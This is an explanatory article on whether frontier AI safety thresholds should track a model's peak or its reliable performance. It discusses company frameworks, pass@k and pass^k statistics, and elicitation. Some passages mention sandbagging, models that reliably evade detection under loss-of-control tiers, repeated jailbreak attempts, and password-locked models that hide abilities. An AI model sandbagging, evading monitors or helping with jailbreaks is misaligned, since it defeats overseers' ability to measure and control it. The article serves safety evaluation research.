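# Should AI safety thresholds follow a model's reliability or its best performance?

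## What safety thresholds measure

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whether it can break into well-defended computer systems, and whether it could speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee. A company's published policy on these tests, called a frontier safety framework, lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for a response, such as stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt to development.

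Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December. Both policies were voluntary, but laws have since built on such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among them, so the wording of a threshold now has consequences outside the company that wrote it.

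The same model can complete a task on one try and fail it on the next, so testers can measure its peak performance or its reliability. Peak performance is the best result they can get with good tools, prompts, training and many tries. Reliability is how dependably the model succeeds over repeated tries and changed conditions. The wording of the frameworks only partly supports the common reading that thresholds follow peak performance.

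### From a feared harm to a required safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, starts from a threat model, which is an account of how someone, or an AI model acting alone, could cause severe harm and which obstacles the AI model would remove. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can identify a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, can measure the ability, and judges that the harm was out of reach with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

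Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented means of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

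A model crosses the biological High threshold if it gives a novice enough help, beyond the tools available in 2021, to make a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. The model's uplift is the improvement over what that person could do without it. A model crosses the Critical threshold if an expert can develop a dangerous new agent with its help, or if it can run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human involvement.

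In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the defenders don't yet know about, in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. For self-improvement, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

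None of these thresholds includes a success rate, though several imply one. An attacker cannot scale up operations with a tool that nearly always breaks, unless each failure wastes very little time or money. An engineer who finishes one job in thirty is not a strong engineer, and a speed-up that lasts for months requires sustained performance. The Critical biological threshold does not imply a success rate, because an expert who develops one new pandemic agent has done the damage, however many designs failed first.

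Anthropic has moved further from fixed triggers. According to GovAI, its early policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. For a model that crosses a threshold, the industry recommendations now call for a "strong argument" that it will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

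### How testers run a dangerous-capability test

Testers use proxies for the events in a threat model because staging the events themselves would be dangerous. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the work into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and has domain experts write tests of the sensitive knowledge each stage requires, including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. The company first runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. Slower and more expensive "deep dives" can follow, either as expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get the model to do harmful work, or as studies in real laboratories.

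The model attempts each task one or more times. An attempt is one complete run, from the instructions to a finish that counts as success or failure. The success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Testers estimate p from the share of attempts that succeeded, and one attempt gives them almost no information about it.

Chance can affect an attempt in several ways. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can make the software always pick the most likely fragment, but small differences in the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic can still change the choice when two fragments are almost equally likely. In a short answer, this may change only the phrasing. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by taking actions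 with tools, may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. In a hacking test, one run might try the mail server first and find a weak password, while another spends its whole budget on a web server that has no flaw. Network delays and tool errors also vary between runs.

Small chances of a mistake add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. The model then succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. Real agents often notice a mistake and recover, which raises the figure. Some failures also have little to do with luck. A model that lacks necessary knowledge will tend to go wrong at the same place every time, so further attempts will help very little.

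Test results therefore depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and testers can do it with better prompts, better tools, further training or more computing time. Any ability they fail to draw out is the elicitation gap, and companies have left such gaps. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where testers take the best of several outputs. The company thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happens, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

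The last step is a judgement based only partly on test scores. At OpenAI, the automated results go into a report for its internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deep dives. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and company leaders make the final decision.

### Where the wording follows the peak

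The *Preparedness Framework* fits the common reading well on elicitation. OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". Its testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and memory). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, testers should also try further training, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. OpenAI still treats the result of a one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because others will find better methods later.

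OpenAI wants to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model, so the peak it measures depends on which adversary it assumes. Someone who can make ten attempts will extract less than someone who can make ten thousand, and the framework doesn't specify how many attempts testers should assume.

OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets legal duties in California and the European Union. The document repeats the lower-bound principle almost unchanged, but its descriptions of dangerous models include reliability. In the second of three cyber tiers, which corresponds to the older High threshold, OpenAI describes a model that "demonstrates consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery". The phrase is in a list of examples and not in the tier's definition, so it is weak evidence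 that OpenAI would deny an inconsistent model a tier 2 rating. The phrase does link consistency to danger in two ways, since an erratic attacker does less damage and is easier to catch.

The tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down a model, go further by including reliability in their definitions. At tier 1 the model "can reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks", and at tier 2 it can "reliably evade detection" under a variety of evaluation methods. At tier 3 monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion, so an occasional success by the overseers no longer counts for much. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement, and may change them substantially.

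Testers can look for a model's best performance and still measure its reliability, if "best performance" means the best setup. The term is easily confused because it can also mean the best attempt, where testers run one setup many times and keep the single success. Finding the best setup involves trying many prompts, tools and rounds of training and keeping whichever works best. If a model succeeds in 40% of attempts with the best scaffold anyone has built, it has been tested with its best setup, and the 40% measures how reliable it is with that setup. OpenAI's wording clearly calls for the best setup, but leaves to judgement whether one success in many attempts is enough.

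Anthropic also states its thresholds in words, and says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide them. For known chemical and biological weapons, the test is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. For new ones, it is whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do without a world-leading specialist. Substituting for an expert suggests fairly dependable work. The threshold for misaligned models, which might act against their developers' intentions, leans towards best performance. It covers widely trusted systems if it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

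Anthropic's threshold for automated research accounts for unreliability through cost. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress, for reasons that likely relate to automated research, would also count. Suppose one attempt at a research task costs half of what a person would charge, and someone can tell for free which attempts worked. At a success rate of 10%, the model needs ten attempts on average, which comes to five times the human price, the most the threshold allows. Checking research is seldom free, but the example illustrates how a threshold can allow many failures without specifying a success rate.

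Other frameworks treat probability differently, and because developers revise them often, the descriptions here apply only to the 2025 versions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, defined its "critical capability levels" for weapons and cyberattacks partly by additional expected harm, which already includes the chance of success. In August 2025, xAI, the maker of Grok, set its limits as rates, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. That rate measures how often safeguards fail, so an extremely capable model could still meet the limit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could manage. It leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and lists a lack of reliable performance among the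 traits that can themselves cause harm.

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic texts.

| Framework | Elicitation | Reliability | Attempts or success rate in the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Full capability the adversary could extract; one-time result is a lower bound | Implied by "scaling" and by a sustained speed-up | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | One-time result is a lower bound | Cyber tier 2, as an example; loss-of-control tiers, in the definitions | None |
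| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No specific advance detail on the deciding evaluations | Implied by "substitute"; "reliably" describes attackers who get past safeguards | None; a cost limit for automated research |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, one of these texts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thinks the document no longer fits the systems it is building. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, not attempts or success rates. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It appears not to have published a new version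 by early December, so the April 2025 thresholds remain in force.

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

How a company handles doubt may matter as much as how it words the threshold. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that the model had, even without direct evidence. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin, which makes it more a practice than a binding rule. In August 2026, OpenAI used the same reasoning for its Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

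The practice follows from the idea that a test result is a lower bound. If a test shows only the least that a model can do, a high score is informative and a low one much less so. OpenAI's automated tests, however, are proxies, so a low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. A company that waited for proof of danger might therefore wait until someone had used the model to cause harm.

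Ruling out a capability takes many attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 26% of the time would still fail ten independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail a hundred in a row about as often. These calculations don't account for a better setup that someone may discover later, and long cyber tasks and laboratory studies are expensive to repeat even ten times.

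Anthropic has had the same difficulty. Under an older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, a model could keep the lower safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

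In practice, companies that are in doubt tend to base decisions on a model's best performance, because a single success in testing shows that the model can do the task. But what a company must rule out still depends on the threshold. If the threshold is "can ever do this", one success is enough to meet it. If it is "does this in at least half of attempts", one success in fifty is fairly good evidence that the model falls short with that setup, and the remaining doubt is about how much a better setup would raise the success rate.

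Choosing whether safety thresholds should follow reliability or best performance means choosing which function of a model's success rates should trigger safeguards. Suppose n tasks represent a threat, and p₁, …, pₙ are the model's success rates on them with the best setup that the relevant actor could plausibly find. A threshold is then a rule of the form "apply safeguards when f(p₁, …, pₙ) is at least c", where f turns the success rates into one number and c is the level that developers or regulators will not accept without safeguards. The function f might give the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k), the average success rate, or the chance that all k attempts succeed (pass^k). Current frameworks contain a good deal of guidance on the setup but almost none on f.

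## Peak, average and consistent success

Testers compute pass@k, pass^k and the average success rate by running a model several times on each task and recording which attempts succeed. The three measures differ only on tasks that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes, comes from research on models that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 short programming problems with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each (pass@1, which is the same as the average success rate) and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each (pass@100). Chen and colleagues took the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and added a better way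 to estimate it.

Pass^k came three years later, in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested models as customer-service agents handling requests from simulated shoppers and airline passengers. An attempt succeeded if the shop's or airline's database was in the one correct state at the end and the model had told the customer what they needed to know. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits discovering solutions, where good checks such as unit tests exist, but that a customer-service agent must get the same request right every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

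### Formulas for one task and for many

Suppose a model's success rate on one task is p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and all k succeed with probability pᵏ. This gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Testers can make attempts roughly independent by starting each one from scratch. Outside a test, an attacker may learn from a failure and do better next time, or the failure may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

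For a set of tasks, testers calculate the value for each task and then average the results. The order of these steps matters, as three problems that Codex attempted illustrate. Chen and colleagues report its success rates on these problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and the other values in the table are calculated from the formulas.

| Problem | Success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
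| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | under 0.1% |
| Decode a scrambled text | 0.5% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 12% |

Applying the formulas to the 36% average would give a pass@10 of 99% and a pass^10 of almost zero, but the true values are 63% and 12%. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, using the average overstates how much extra attempts help and understates how consistent the model is.

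The best test settings also depend on k. One of them, temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each fragment of text. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Attempts differ more at the higher temperature, which helps when only one has to work. Testers who tune a model for its first attempt will therefore tend to underestimate what someone could get from it with a hundred attempts.

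### Estimates from a few runs

Testers never see p itself. They see c successes in n runs and have to estimate from those. The standard estimates for one task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all the ways to pick k of the n runs. C(n − c, k) counts the picks that contain only failures, and C(c, k) those that contain only successes. Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimate and used it with 200 runs per problem, while Yao and colleagues gave the matching one for pass^k. Both are unbiased, meaning that if testers repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. The obvious shortcut is to put c/n into the formulas in place of p. On average this gives a pass@k that is too low and a pass^k that is too high.

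An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single experiment. Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The estimate for pass^8 is C(8, 8) / C(10, 8), or 1/45, which is 2.2%. The shortcut gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and treats the 2.2% as the real chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

With ten runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8, the chance that a model succeeds in all of eight attempts, is correct on average but imprecise. It can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, depending on whether the model succeeded at most seven times, or eight, nine or ten times. If the true success rate is 80%, about 32% of experiments will give 0%, 30% will give 2.2%, 27% will give 20% and 11% will give 100%. These results average 16.8%, the correct value, but a tester who runs the experiment once gets only one of the four.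 The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would average about 29%. After eight successes in ten, the shortcut gives 16.8%, which is correct only if the true rate is 80%. That result is compatible with true rates from about 49% to 94%, over which pass^8 runs from 0.3% to 63%.

A useful estimate of pass^k requires many more than k runs, and even 16 runs are few for pass^8. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of several tasks. A single failure lowered a task's estimated pass^8 to 50%, and a second lowered it to 23%.

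A large set of tasks averages out some of this noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, running each task ten times for every combination of model, software and temperature tested. The share of tasks solved still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes through the set, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs on the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the problem.

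### What an average hides

Recent results on a cybersecurity test show how much success rates can differ between tasks. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It contains 262 compiled files built from 19 programs, including games, firmware and malware, and some of the files have protections that make analysis harder. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

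If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It failed all four attempts on 31.3% of the tasks, about eight times the share this predicts. Its success rate must have been very low on a large group of tasks and much higher on the others. Astra's shortfall is smaller in absolute terms. A uniform 88% success rate would have left about 0.02% of tasks unsolved after four attempts, and Astra left 0.8% unsolved.

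OpenAI's two percentages for Sol do not determine how its success rates were spread. The two invented patterns below both fit those percentages to within a fraction of a percentage point.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 81% on 69% of tasks, zero on the rest | 100% on half the tasks, 15% on 39%, zero on 11% |
| Solved in one attempt | 56% | 56% |
| Solved within 4 attempts | 69% | 69% |
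| Solved within 100 attempts | 69% | 89% |
| Solved in all of 4 attempts | 30% | 50% |

Someone with 100 attempts could solve no more tasks than someone with four under pattern A, but could solve a further fifth of the tasks under pattern B. The two models might therefore fall on different sides of a threshold based on pass@100 or pass^4, even though their published scores are the same. To tell the patterns apart, testers would need the success rate on each task, or at least the scores for several values of k.

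The scores also depend on the setup. In a separate test of attacks on recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser, OpenAI reports that Sol scored 5.5% under the test's 300-turn limit and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. A threshold that specifies a success rate therefore also has to specify the model's tools, the settings and the scoring rules.

Differences in success rate between tasks also affect measures of consistency. GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks, its chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was 25%. It would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance of success on every task. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% within five attempts and 15.5% in all five. With the same success rate on every task, it would have solved 88% within five attempts and 0.5% in all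 five. A stronger model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures.

### Why further attempts keep helping

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. This is the same quantity as pass@k. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in one attempt and 56% within 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. These gains are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked.

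Coverage often kept rising across the whole range, from one attempt to 10,000, and Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve usually fitted it:

coverage ≈ exp(−a·k⁻ᵇ)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. The quantity a·k⁻ᵇ is a power law, so each doubling of the number of attempts shrinks it by the same factor. Some curves fitted badly. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

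The curve was puzzling because the formula for a single task predicts much faster improvement. Each further attempt multiplies the chance of having failed every time by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially, which is eventually faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at jailbreaking, or getting past a model's safeguards, with 159 harmful requests. The exponential prediction held for each problem or request, but the average across them usually followed a power law.

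Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difference to the hardest tasks. After k attempts, a model will probably have solved most tasks whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, so the unsolved ones are mainly those with p below about 1/k. If the number of tasks near p = 0 follows pᵇ⁻¹, the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k⁻ᵇ, which is the power law that Brown and colleagues had seen. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is a tenth after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this kind of distribution of very hard tasks.

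The theory also explains why a small Llama 3 model was an exception. As attackers kept trying to jailbreak it, their average success rate rose faster than a power law, and they eventually succeeded with every harmful request. The model had no group of requests that were nearly impossible to jailbreak to slow the rise in the average.

Safety tests that make only a few attempts per task reveal little about the hardest tasks. After ten attempts, a task that a model solves once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one it can never solve, but an attacker with several thousand attempts would notice the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating pass@k from the fitted distribution. In their simulations, this method forecast the power law as accurately as the usual one and used 100 to 10,000 times less computing. The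 forecast still assumes a shape for the distribution close to zero, where testers have the least data.

### Consistent failure

A model that fails every time is perfectly consistent. This matters for thresholds because some published measures of reliability give such a model the highest possible score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University built the most developed set of these measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They score the consistency of a model's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's chance of success on a single attempt, and average the scores over tasks. The formula is based on the variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is 50%. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

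The consistency score is 1 when a model always fails or always succeeds at a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Success rates of 10% and 90% both score 0.64. A threshold set at a high consistency score would therefore cover models that cannot do a dangerous task at all, and miss one that succeeds half the time. The Princeton group wanted measures that are separate from accuracy, which makes sense for a company that already knows an agent's success rate and wants to know how steady it is. A danger threshold would have to combine the score with the success rate.

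*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses a ratio with a similar weakness. The ratio divides pass^3 by pass@1, so a model that always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others gets a perfect 1. Pass^k alone avoids the problem because it is zero for a model that always fails.

Models with the same peak score can still differ in consistency. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each of a set of office and dialogue tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 82.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@3), but Claude solved 67.8% all three times and Gemini 57.8%. A rule based on pass@3 would treat the two models as equal.

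Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. The group also compares the actions a model took and the time and money it used.
- **Robustness** is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The group makes tools fail, changes data formats and rewords the instructions, then divides the new accuracy by the old one.
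- **Predictability** is whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. If it reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time, and its confidence should be higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.
- **Safety**, in a narrow sense, is whether the damage from failures stays bounded. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model breaks a rule times the average severity when it does.

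Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average. The same objection applies to any threshold that averages over harms of very different sizes.

Tool failures can make a model less consistent while barely affecting its peak success, so measuring only the peak can miss their effect. Ye and colleagues caused up to 60% of a model's calls to simulated services to fail or run slowly. The models still usually succeeded at least once in three attempts, and this rate (pass@3) hardly changed. But the rate at which they succeeded all three times (pass^3) fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

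### How many runs a claim needs

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, statisticians usually set the upper limit on its success rate at the rate that would produce n straight failures one time in twenty. This rate, p, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three. Likewise, if a model succeeds in all n attempts, its failure rate could still be about 3/n.

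| Attempts, all with the same result | If all succeed, the success rate is at least | If all fail, the success rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

To show 99% reliability, a company would need 299 successes in a row. If the model failed once, the company would need 473 attempts in all. Running that many attempts is feasible for a short programming problem but not for most laboratory studies.

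Claims about "every run" are hard to interpret without the number of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke into its hardest range in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. With 95% confidence, five successes out of five would put a model's success rate at 55% or more, and ten out of ten would put it at 74% or more. The word "completed" also matters, because leaving out runs that stopped when the model got stuck would hide failures, whereas leaving out runs that stopped because a server crashed would not.

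Testers can spread their attempts over many tasks instead of repeating one, but this measures the model's average success rate across tasks rather than its reliability on a single task. If a model tries each of 299 randomly chosen tasks once and succeeds every time, its average success rate on the larger group they were chosen from is probably at least 99%. It could still fail every time on a few tasks in that group.

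Ruling out success by a persistent attacker takes far more attempts than the table suggests. After 100 failures in a row, a model's success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 10%, testers would need 2,844 consecutive failures, with a setup at least as good as the attacker's.

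## Why tests look for the best performance

Failures in a test are reassuring only if the testers' setup was as good as anything an attacker could put together, and attackers can keep looking for a better one long after the test is over. The argument for basing thresholds on peak performance starts from this problem. It has three premises:

1. A threshold must hold for whatever people can make the model do during its life, not only for what it does on release day.
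2. Tests before release understate this.
3. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it.

If all three are true, a developer should act on the best result its testers have found and leave a margin for what they have missed.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They advised testers to use the best available techniques, treat the results as a lower bound and consider a "safety buffer", so that safeguards start below the level of ability the developer fears. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

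METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, sets a stricter standard for ruling out a danger. The developer must find a task that the dangerous ability requires and that the model cannot do, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with the full weights might make. The developer also repeats the tests at least every six months, because techniques improve.

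Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the lower-bound idea into a formula. Suppose danger runs along a scale, the model's true level is y, and the threshold T is below y. Testers report the highest level that any test detects. If the tests have the same sensitivity, r, at every level, the chance that the reported level falls below T is e^(−r(y − T)). With r = 2, testers miss a model half a unit above the threshold 37% of the time. Doubling r cuts this to 14%. The formula assumes that a test never detects a danger that isn't there, so the reported level can be below the true level but never above it.

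### Tools, prompts and later methods

Davidson and colleagues compared very different techniques by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, a measure they call the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the techniques they reviewed matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt matched more than a 26-fold increase on one set of language tests and required no extra training. When a technique did need fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, it typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

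Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other researchers' papers, which tend to feature the tests where a new technique does well. A large factor can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. So the estimates are better evidence that the gap was large and cheap to close in 2023 than of how large it is today.

Testers can't apply a technique that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and two years later described how to train it to follow instructions, which took about 0.3% of the original training computation. Based on how strongly human raters preferred the results, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain at a factor of over 3,900. The same training brought no gain on many standard language tests, so a later method can greatly improve one ability without improving others.

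### More computing time per attempt

Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, in each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of raising this limit. The team, mostly from AISI, gave six models five attempts per task under each of two conditions. The models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the software summarised their earlier work when it became too long. The table compares the results with those at the highest token limit testers typically use.

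| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
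| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests are unsurprising because the budget didn't double, so HealthBench is the real exception. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

Hacking tasks provide good feedback, and models do much better on them with a larger token budget. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon on short hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports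 that attempts with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, and every attempt cost less than $60.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. One of its simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers sometimes accept a limit that understates a model's ability for the sake of comparison. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some of its time-horizon estimates because, without it, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

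### Abilities that a model does not show

A model may have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Naturally occurring cases are hard to study because researchers rarely know which abilities they have missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

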